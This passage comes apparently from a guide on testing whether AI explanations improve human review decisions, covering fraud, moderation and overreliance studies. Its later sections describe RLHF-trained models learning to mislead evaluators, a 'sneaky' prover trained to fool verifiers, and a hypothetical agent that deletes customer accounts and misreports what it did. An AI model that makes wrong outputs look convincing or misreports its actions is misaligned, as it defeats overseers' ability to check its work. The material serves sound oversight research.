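| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
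| With random facts | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score saved time and cut escalations by more than half. None of the explanations significantly reduced lost revenue or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. The analysts made about the same decisions with the placebos as with the real explanations.

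These times include ten minutes that the researchers added for every escalated order to cover the senior analyst's work. Without that addition, an order took roughly 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a placebo, so even a panel with no useful information slowed the analysts down. Counting only the analysts' own work, SHAP slowed them by about 26 percent, compared with the 31 percent used in the earlier queue calculation.

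Explanations did make the analysts more confident. They gave their decisions the highest confidence rating 24 percent of the time with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. Revenue loss was also highest with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance. With the placebos, confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. The analysts also rated the quality of the information lower than when they had only the order details, even though those details were still on the screen. They evidently noticed that the placebos were poor explanations, but did not escalate more orders as a result.

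### Why the conclusions differ

The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier experiment's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The results clearly conflict only on the effect of showing analysts the score alone, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 5.6 points in 2022. Explanations looked useful in 2021 largely because the analysts had done so badly with only the score.

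The artificial base rate may explain some of this. Judging by the published rates, the analysts rejected 19 to 26 percent of orders when half were fraudulent and 12 to 22 percent when 15 percent were. They seem to have expected the usual amount of fraud in a very unusual sample. If half the orders are fraudulent, someone who rejects a quarter of all orders cannot catch more than half of the fraud.

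People can also adjust to a new base rate. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous. When it was 10 percent, they missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. In batches with a higher share, they missed a smaller percentage of the cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. A reviewer who adjusts like this during a test where half the items are harmful may catch harmful items that they would miss at work.

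The base rate also changes how much each kind of error affects accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, the analysts caught 49.3 percent of fraud with the score and 38.4 percent with SHAP. Because fraud was rare and they blocked slightly fewer legitimate orders with SHAP, their accuracy was almost the same, at about 82 percent. If they had made errors at the same rates in a sample with 50 percent fraud, their accuracy would have been 68.7 percent with the score and 63.9 percent with SHAP.

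The choice of measure can't fully explain the different conclusions, since explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in 2022 either. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the base rate, the available actions, the sample size and the questions all at once, and the analysts had more practice by then. The two experiments therefore show that the design of a test can matter, but not which change mattered most. Chance may also have contributed, because the 2021 result for the score alone is based on only 200 orders.

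### What the null result leaves open

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that an explanation has no effect, or that the test was too small to detect one. The 500 orders in each arm of the 2022 experiment included only about 75 fraudulent ones. If the true catch rate is near 50 percent, the smallest difference between two arms that such a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about:

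2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.23

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no result at a rate of 50 percent (0.5 × 0.5). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detection. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a change of roughly 23 percentage points in the catch rate, or 20 points with the researchers' looser threshold. At the 5 percent threshold, it would miss a fall from 50 to 40 percent about three times in four.

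The catch rate was about 9 to 11 points lower with real explanations than with the score alone. For SHAP, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 points lower to about 5 points higher. The experiment is good evidence against a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out serious harm.

To test whether their conclusion depended on the assumed costs, Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the cost of approving fraud from one to six times the order's value, along with the other costs. They never found a significant difference in lost revenue, but every version of the analysis used the same 75 or so fraudulent orders in each arm. They calculated the chance of detecting an effect only for decision time. For the explanations, that chance was almost 70 percent.

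A test needs about 390 fraudulent items in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 40 percent. If 15 percent of flagged items are fraudulent, each arm needs 2,600 flagged items. Reviewing them at 51 seconds each would take about 37 hours per arm.

Rare errors cause the same difficulty in newer studies. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal claims with and without an AI assistant that cited its evidence. The assistant raised accuracy and cut review time by 24 to 34 percent. But the filings contained few defects, so on some requirements the apparent changes in the share of defects people found were due to only one or two cases.

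The figure of 390 also assumes that every decision is independent, while decisions by one reviewer tend to resemble each other. If different reviewers work in each arm, the number of items has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of harmful items each reviewer sees and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. Suppose ρ is only 0.02. With 30 reviewers in each arm, the test would need about 520 harmful items per arm, or 3,400 flagged ones. With three reviewers in each arm, no number of items would be enough, because a few unusually good or bad reviewers could always account for the difference.

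The fraud experiments reduced this problem by having all three analysts work in every arm, so each arm had the same mix of skill. These analysts were the only ones available for this work, so the results apply directly to that team, but three people are too few to show how other analysts would respond.

Because each analyst worked in every arm, the sequence of the arms could also have affected the results. All three analysts started with the order details, then got the score, and then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. People usually speed up with practice, so practice may account for part of the 28 seconds that the score seemed to save. Practice would also have made the analysts faster by the time they saw explanations, so the slowdown there is more convincing, unless they were getting tired or bored. It may still overstate the delay in ordinary work, since at least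 some of the analysts checked the explanations against the order details more carefully than they might have in a live queue.

### Explanations that made moderators faster

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, varied the order of their conditions and found a benefit. They tested 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged 2,400 text posts from a research collection of hateful and harmless messages, with 800 posts in each of three conditions:

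- the post alone
- the post with a generic explanation, which gave the policy rule that the post supposedly broke
- the post with a structured explanation, which marked the relevant words and labeled them, for example as the target of the attack or as a dehumanizing comparison

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent (p < 0.001). Generic explanations had no measurable effect, with an estimated change of 0.02 seconds (p = 0.94). Over seven hours, a moderator with structured explanations could judge about 1,500 posts instead of 1,390.

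In a survey afterward, 60 percent of the moderators said they had used the structured explanations consistently. By contrast, 80 percent said they had looked at the generic ones only when in doubt, and 12 percent said they had ignored them. Experienced moderators already know the rules, so a copy of the rule tells them little. Marks on the post can direct them to the words that matter, although some moderators said they still had to read the whole post for context.

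Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, either on harmless posts whose explanations wrongly called them violations or on hateful posts whose explanations gave the wrong reason. Each group made up 10 percent of the posts, or about 2,000 decisions per condition. If those decisions were independent, the study had a good chance of detecting a change of about 5 percentage points. Its actual precision was lower because the same 25 people made repeated decisions, but this is still much stronger evidence that the explanations did no harm than the 75 fraudulent orders could provide.

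The explanations were more accurate than software could produce at the time. The best published model scored only about 53 percent on a standard measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels, so the researchers took the explanations from human annotations and added errors, leaving 80 percent correct. About 90 percent of the posts broke the rules. The study therefore shows how mostly accurate explanations affect moderators when most flagged posts are harmful. Moderators might respond differently if most flags were false alarms.

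Three moderators were slower with structured explanations, and all three had seen those explanations first. Nearly half of all the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually judge, so they may have needed time to get used to the posts. About a third of the moderators started with each condition, so the order had little effect on the average. If everyone had started with the structured explanations, the study might have found that these explanations saved no time.

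### Why proxy tasks and ratings mislead

Tests on professionals are expensive, so researchers often use an easier task or ask people what they think of an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked both shortcuts with a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food was high in fat. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. It explained its judgment either by listing the main ingredients it had recognized or by showing four plates it considered similar.

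In the proxy task, 183 online participants predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 others made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation.

| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correctly predicted the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 38% | 62% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 63% | 37% |
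| Real task: right when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Real task: right when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Performance on the proxy task did not predict any difference between the explanations in the real task. There, people preferred the ingredient list, although they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the pictures made the mistake easy to see. People in the proxy task did prefer the similar plates, but a designer with two conflicting sets of preferences could not have known which to believe.

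Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, which they can skip when they have a decision to make. Asking people to think aloud may also make them study it. When 11 people talked through the real task, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. A designer who has reviewers talk through a new screen may therefore learn little about how they will use it alone.

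People who saw explanations were also more accurate overall (74 percent) than those who saw only the AI's recommendation (68 percent, p = 0.02). The test treated about 2,000 decisions as independent even though 84 people made them, so the gain is less certain than the p-value suggests.

Ratings are still a common form of evidence that explanations are useful. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) concludes that its explanations are ready for use in audits after 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated them above lists of features. The fraud analysts also rated real explanations well, but their decisions did not measurably improve.

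Interviews are more useful for deciding what to test next. The fraud analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the order, a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been, and a screen that showed the important facts without scrolling.

### Measuring overreliance

Studies that measure decisions don't always count the same thing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Accuracy was the most common measure. The review found three competing ways to classify a decision:

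| First judgment, AI's advice, final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 items before seeing the AI's verdicts, 40 of which are wrong. On 15 of those 40, the reviewer had already made the same mistake and keeps that answer. On the other 25, the reviewer was right at first but switches to the AI's wrong answer 5 times. The traditional view counts both the 15 shared mistakes and the 5 switches as overreliance, so the rate is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent. The appropriateness view counts only the cases where the reviewer started out right, so the rate is 5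 out of 25, or 20 percent. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same 5 switches by every case of initial disagreement. If the reviewer also disagreed at first with 15 of the AI's right answers, that rate is 5 out of 40, or 12.5 percent.

An organization that wants to know how often reviewers accept wrong outputs needs the 50 percent figure. The 20 percent figure better measures how often the AI changed a correct judgment, but it requires reviewers to judge each item before they see the AI's answer. Judging first can itself reduce overreliance, so a test should include this step only if reviewers will also do it at work.

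### Running the test

1. Define the decision and its costs, and use the value framework to check that reviewers working without the explanation have room to improve.

2. Use the real task, the reviewers who do it, and their usual screen and time limit. One fraud analyst found the 2022 experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer orders to review in the time allowed. A test during a quiet week could miss the effects of a full queue.

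3. Keep the real base rate, and find reliable answers. Later outcomes, such as disputed charges, or a specialist's investigation are better than a vote among reviewers. In the blood-cell experiments, a majority of seven people missed an even larger share of the cancerous cells than individuals did when those cells were rare. Planted items can supply more harmful cases, but too many will change the base rate that reviewers experience. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the items on which they got feedback were cancerous instead of a fifth, although the rate among the other items stayed the same.

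4. Compare four arms: no AI, the AI's output or score alone, the AI with the explanation, and the AI with a placebo. The difference between the second and third arms is the behavioral value of the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study of anesthesiologists that compared an AI with explanations only against no AI, and therefore couldn't show what the explanations added. A recent experiment on toxic chatbot replies, in *ComplLLM* (2026), includes separate conditions for no AI, the AI's prediction and an explanatory hint. Placebos belong in a test on past cases, since a misleading panel in a live queue could harm customers.

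5. Decide who sees which arm, and when. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials dealt with the way people change as they keep using an algorithm. If a reviewer sees explanations on a random half of the items, what they learn from those items can affect their decisions on the rest. Wang and Baiocchi recommend having some reviewers always use the tool and others never use it, while the remainder start or stop at different times. This separates the immediate effect from the effect of getting used to it. An explanation might raise the catch rate by 5 points on the first day, then lose 8 points as reviewers stop checking it, for a total effect of −3. A team too small for this design can have everyone work in every arm, in an order that varies from person to person.

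6. Report results for right and wrong outputs separately, so that a change in discrimination is not mistaken for a change in the acceptance threshold. Also record the total cost of errors, the time per item and the escalation rate. Keep the reviewer's own time separate from the time that escalated items take, because a few escalations can greatly change the average.

7. Choose the smallest worthwhile effect before starting, and set the sample size to match. In a full queue, a reviewer who catches half of the harmful items might need to catch about 65 percent to make up for the time an explanation takes. Telling a gain that large from no gain takes about 170 harmful items in each arm, or 1,130 flagged items at a base rate of 15 percent, before allowing for repeated decisions by the same reviewers. If the confidence interval for the gain lies entirely below 15 points, the organization should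 remove the explanation from that queue or shorten it and test again. If the interval includes both 15 points and zero, the test was too small to decide.

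## Judging work the reviewer could not have done

Fraud analysts and content moderators can judge a flagged item without an AI, so they can compare its output with their own opinion. When a model does work that would take reviewers days, or that they don't know how to do, they can't redo the task to compare results and must rely on whatever they can check. The model may also have been trained on human approval, and people can approve output that seems right but isn't.

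### Thirty minutes to review 27 hours of work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on the output of a 27-hour task has about 2 percent of the time a skilled person would have needed to do it. A model with that time horizon fails about half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about such an output should consider it as likely to be wrong as right.

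The 27-hour figure is rough because it depends on how long METR's human testers took. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. A 30-minute review would be 4 percent of the low figure and less than 1 percent of the high one.

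Work that takes a long time to do can still be quick to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number can take computers months, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply the factors and compare the result. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and 30 minutes may be more than enough to check some of them.

Other work has no such check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A reviewer who lacks the time to judge such work therefore can't rely on another model to judge it. Many projects combine both kinds of work. Software can confirm that the calculations in a statistical analysis are correct, but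 someone still has to judge whether it used the right data.

### When training rewards approval

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't always tell right outputs from wrong ones, their approval rate is:

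approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Here *c* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* is the share of right outputs the raters accept, and *b* is the share of wrong ones they accept. A model can raise its approval by getting more outputs right, which increases *c*, or by making its mistakes more convincing, which increases *b*. If half its outputs are right, raising *b* from 40 to 65 percent adds 12.5 points of approval with no increase in right answers.

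Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens, using two small open-weight models. One answered questions about a passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. People evaluated each model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a question with two possible answers, the model's choice and argument, and the passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people need about a quarter of an hour to read. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. There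 were 250 questions and 250 programming problems. Evaluators never saw the same question or problem twice and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

The question-answering model was trained separately with two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of people using a public chatbot site.

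| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the training, the models were hardly better at their tasks, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

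With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were right, evaluators accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Someone who had only become easier to convince would still accept right answers at least as often as wrong ones. The arguments therefore seem to have made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, in addition to any effect on how readily they accepted answers.

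The programming results show how a model can learn to pass the tests a reviewer usually writes. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to depend more on testing.

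In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of all the tests available for the problem. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the available tests. Given three of those tests chosen at random, the trained model's program would have failed at least one about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.268³). A reviewer would gain more from running a few randomly chosen tests on a program like this than from reading an explanation of its code.

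### A disputed result

The training behind these results had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post in the blog track of a machine learning conference. During training, the software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length, and in roughly 87 percent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not identify correct answers, so training could reward only plausible arguments.

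Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with the general reward. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. With full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

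They did not retrain the other two models or repeat any of the tests on people. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. The reply has some merit, since real raters are often in a hurry. But even a hurried rater can look up one claim in the passage, which the reward model did not have.

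The experiment is still good evidence that outputs a model has learned to make convincing can mislead reviewers who have only a few minutes, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern and point out that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements). High ratings therefore do not guarantee that an explanation is honest, though this result does not show how many misleading statements a careful reviewer would catch.

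### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with grade-school math problems. One model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, estimates whether they are correct. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role.

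Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices both roles. It earns the most for solutions that suit its role and that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties. Let *v* be the verifier's verdict, where 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject".

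- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and *v* = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover of the same kind, if the solution is incorrect, *v* = 0.

Completeness fails when the helpful prover gets a problem wrong or the verifier rejects a correct solution, which is underreliance. Soundness fails when the verifier accepts a wrong solution, which is overreliance. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes provers that can produce any possible solution, which real models can't. Soundness also requires the verifier to resist every possible deception, and experiments can test only some of them.

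In most experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier a tenth of that size made the training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. In the main test, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

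When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved fewer problems.

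The evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten people. They saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers call the study potentially flawed. The main test used the helpful prover's own mistakes, which it had not been trained to make convincing.

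Adults can also solve grade-school problems. The time limit made judging harder, but the judges had the necessary knowledge, so the experiment may not apply to a reviewer who could not follow the solution even with a whole day. The training also needs problems with known answers, and there may be none for work that nobody can check. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to write clearly on problems with known answers and continue to do so on others, but they did not test this.

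### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, about 60 percent compared with 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Whether it is worth paying depends on how much better reviewers become. Suppose they accept 80 percent of right solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones from the more accurate model, but 95 percent of right and 15 percent of wrong ones from the legible model. For every 100 problems, they would accept:

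| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, hard to check | 64 | 10 |
| 60% accurate, easy to check | 57 | 6 |
| 80% accurate, easy to check | 76 | 3 |

With the legible model, the reviewer accepts seven fewer right solutions and four fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice only if accepting a wrong solution does more than 1.75 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. A model in the last row would be better than either.

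Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to build such a model by dividing the work between two models. One, the *solver*, learns only to get the right answer. The other, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. To train the verifier to detect deception, a sneaky version of the translator has the right answer but writes an argument for a wrong one.

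The solver was 57.0 percent accurate alone and 56.9 percent accurate with the translator on 1,024 test problems. Kim and Lee also trained a model with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues', and it reached only 22.3 percent. That comparison may exaggerate the solver's advantage, because the older method's model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. They used small models, including one from 2023, and trained them for two rounds.

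Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, but as with the reasoning formats described earlier, people can prefer a tidy format and still miss its errors. The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and a faithful translation of its reasoning on those problems would support a wrong answer. The method would help a reviewer only if the translation made the mistake easier to see, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

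### Evidence from inside the model

Tools that examine a model's internal activity give a reviewer evidence that does not depend on the model's own account of its work. In principle, such a tool could reveal a problem even when every step of the written argument looks right. The simplest kind is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is producing a flawed answer.

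Wen and colleagues tested a probe on their RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than chance. It was based on a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a certain trigger. A model trained to insert flaws may have some internal sign that it is doing so, while a model that has learned to write plausible answers may have no internal sign that a given answer is wrong. The experiment did not test this explanation, but the result is a reason to test tools that read a model's internals on the kind of error a reviewer expects to see.

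Guo and colleagues applied their value framework to a tool that describes internal features in words. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless ones. For each test comment, they had one of the models, chosen at random, continue the text. The reader had to decide whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments, so the payoff was accuracy.

The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. This one had 8,192 units. The language model Qwen3-14B read texts that strongly activated each feature and described in a sentence or two what they had in common. The reader, also Qwen3-14B, saw the comment, the continuation and descriptions of the one to five most important features, so the results are not about people.

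| Features shown | Gain in the reader's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With three features, the explanations alone contained about 96 percent of the value available in the task, so an ideal reader would have gained almost nothing from a fourth or fifth. The actual reader kept improving up to five features but gained only 4 percentage points, leaving most of the available information unused. Guo and colleagues suggest that training readers might help.

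The instructions may have caused part of the shortfall. Qwen3-14B had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which differs slightly from whether it had learned from toxic comments. A model trained on harmless text can still continue an offensive comment in an offensive way. A human auditor might use the descriptions better or worse than Qwen3-14B did, and would need time to read them. The experiment did not limit reading time.

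The value of a 4-point gain also depends on whether the decision is about one output or the whole model. If a reader without the descriptions does no better than chance, and the descriptions raise accuracy to 54 percent, they are little help to a reviewer deciding about one output. An auditor deciding about the whole model can examine many outputs, and a majority vote over about 400 independent judgments would be right roughly 95 percent of the time. In practice, the judgments would share some mistakes, so the auditor would need more judgments, and even then an error that affected all of them would remain.

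Guo and colleagues based their task on an earlier audit by Marks and colleagues, which also used features from a sparse autoencoder to look for a problem introduced in training. An experiment to test whether such tools help auditors would have to give some teams the tool and others the same access and time without it, then compare how many in each group find the problem.

### Usefulness within a time limit

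For work that reviewers could not have done, the behavioral value of an explanation needs two more conditions, a time limit and a pool of outputs that includes convincing mistakes. *Time-bounded usefulness* is the improvement in a stated decision, by a stated reader, within a stated number of minutes, on outputs selected to be convincing. For a decision *d*, reader *r*, time limit *t* and pool of outputs *S*, it is:

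*U*(*d*, *r*, *t*, *S*) = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it

Both groups have the same number of minutes, so time spent on the explanation reduces the time left for checking. If the explanation takes 12 minutes to read, a reviewer with 15 minutes has 3 left, and one with an hour has 48. An organization should therefore measure usefulness separately for each time limit it uses.

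The choice of outputs can reverse the result. Suppose a model writes programs that calculate pension payments, and an engineer has 30 minutes to accept or reject each one. Accepting a wrong program counts as a loss of 100, and rejecting a right one counts as a loss of 10. Of every 100 programs, 20 are wrong.

| | Right programs accepted | Ordinary wrong programs accepted | Convincing wrong programs accepted |
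|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| With the explanation | 95% | 20% | 75% |

The explanation reduces the average cost per program from 6.8 to 4.4 if all the mistakes are ordinary, a usefulness of 2.4, but raises it from 12.8 to 15.4 if all of them are convincing, a usefulness of −2.6. It does more harm than good once about 48 percent of the mistakes are convincing. Someone who tested it only on ordinary mistakes would recommend using it, without learning that it can do harm.

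The experiments described above each meet some of the conditions:

| Experiment | Reader and time limit | Wrong outputs trained to be convincing | Comparison with and without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 45 people, 3 or 10 minutes | Yes, though with flawed training | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues, main test | 75 people, 45 seconds | No | No, only between solutions from different stages of training |
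| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | 10 people, 1 minute | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | A language model, no limit | No | Yes |

### Choosing convincing mistakes

To build the pool, an organization could have the model attempt each task many times and keep the wrong outputs that one group of reviewers accepted. A second group would then take the test. If the first group works without the explanation, which is the obvious design, the pool will contain mistakes that are especially hard to catch without it, and the explanation will look more useful than it is. A fairer pool would draw half of its mistakes from those accepted by reviewers who had the explanation and half from those accepted by reviewers who didn't.

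If the model also writes the explanation, it should be able to adapt the explanation to what convinces reviewers. A developer who expects reviewers to see a summary of the reasoning will probably end up training the model on reactions to those summaries. The test should therefore include mistakes whose explanations were also selected to convince people, as the sneaky prover's solutions were.

The correct outputs need to be as polished as the wrong ones. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to recognize the style of outputs with planted mistakes instead of finding the mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier faced this problem. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart almost perfectly, apparently from superficial features. By the last round it barely could, and the verifier had to learn something closer to correctness.

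Somebody also has to know which outputs are wrong. For some tasks, software can check the answers, and the reviewer works without it. For others, an organization can use old projects whose faults were found later, or give nonspecialists work that specialists can check. Wen and colleagues did something similar with the passages, taking the right answers from people who had no time limit.

A nonspecialist's result is only indirect evidence of how well a specialist will judge work that no specialist can check, because the gap in knowledge may be larger and a more capable model may make different kinds of mistakes. An organization can look for early signs of trouble by repeating the test on each new model with the same decision, the same time limit and equally skilled reviewers, but a new set of convincing mistakes. If explanations become less useful from one model to the next, the organization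 should plan for a longer review or a different check before they stop being useful at all.

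## Reviewing flagged actions by AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, running commands and operating other software. When a monitor flags an agent's action, the reviewer has to judge it after it may already have changed files or customer records, and the log they need to understand it may be thousands of lines long.

Suppose a company tells an agent, "Delete the test accounts created before June 1." At 2:02 p.m. the agent deletes 412 accounts from the customer database and reports that it has removed 412 test accounts. At 2:06 a monitor raises an alert. Three of the deleted accounts belonged to customers, because the agent had selected every old account whose email address contained "test", including that of a shop called Latest Fashions. The other 409 were test accounts. The engineer on duty knows none of this yet. The database keeps deleted accounts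 for an hour, so she has until 3:02 to restore the three customer accounts.

### From the action to the alert

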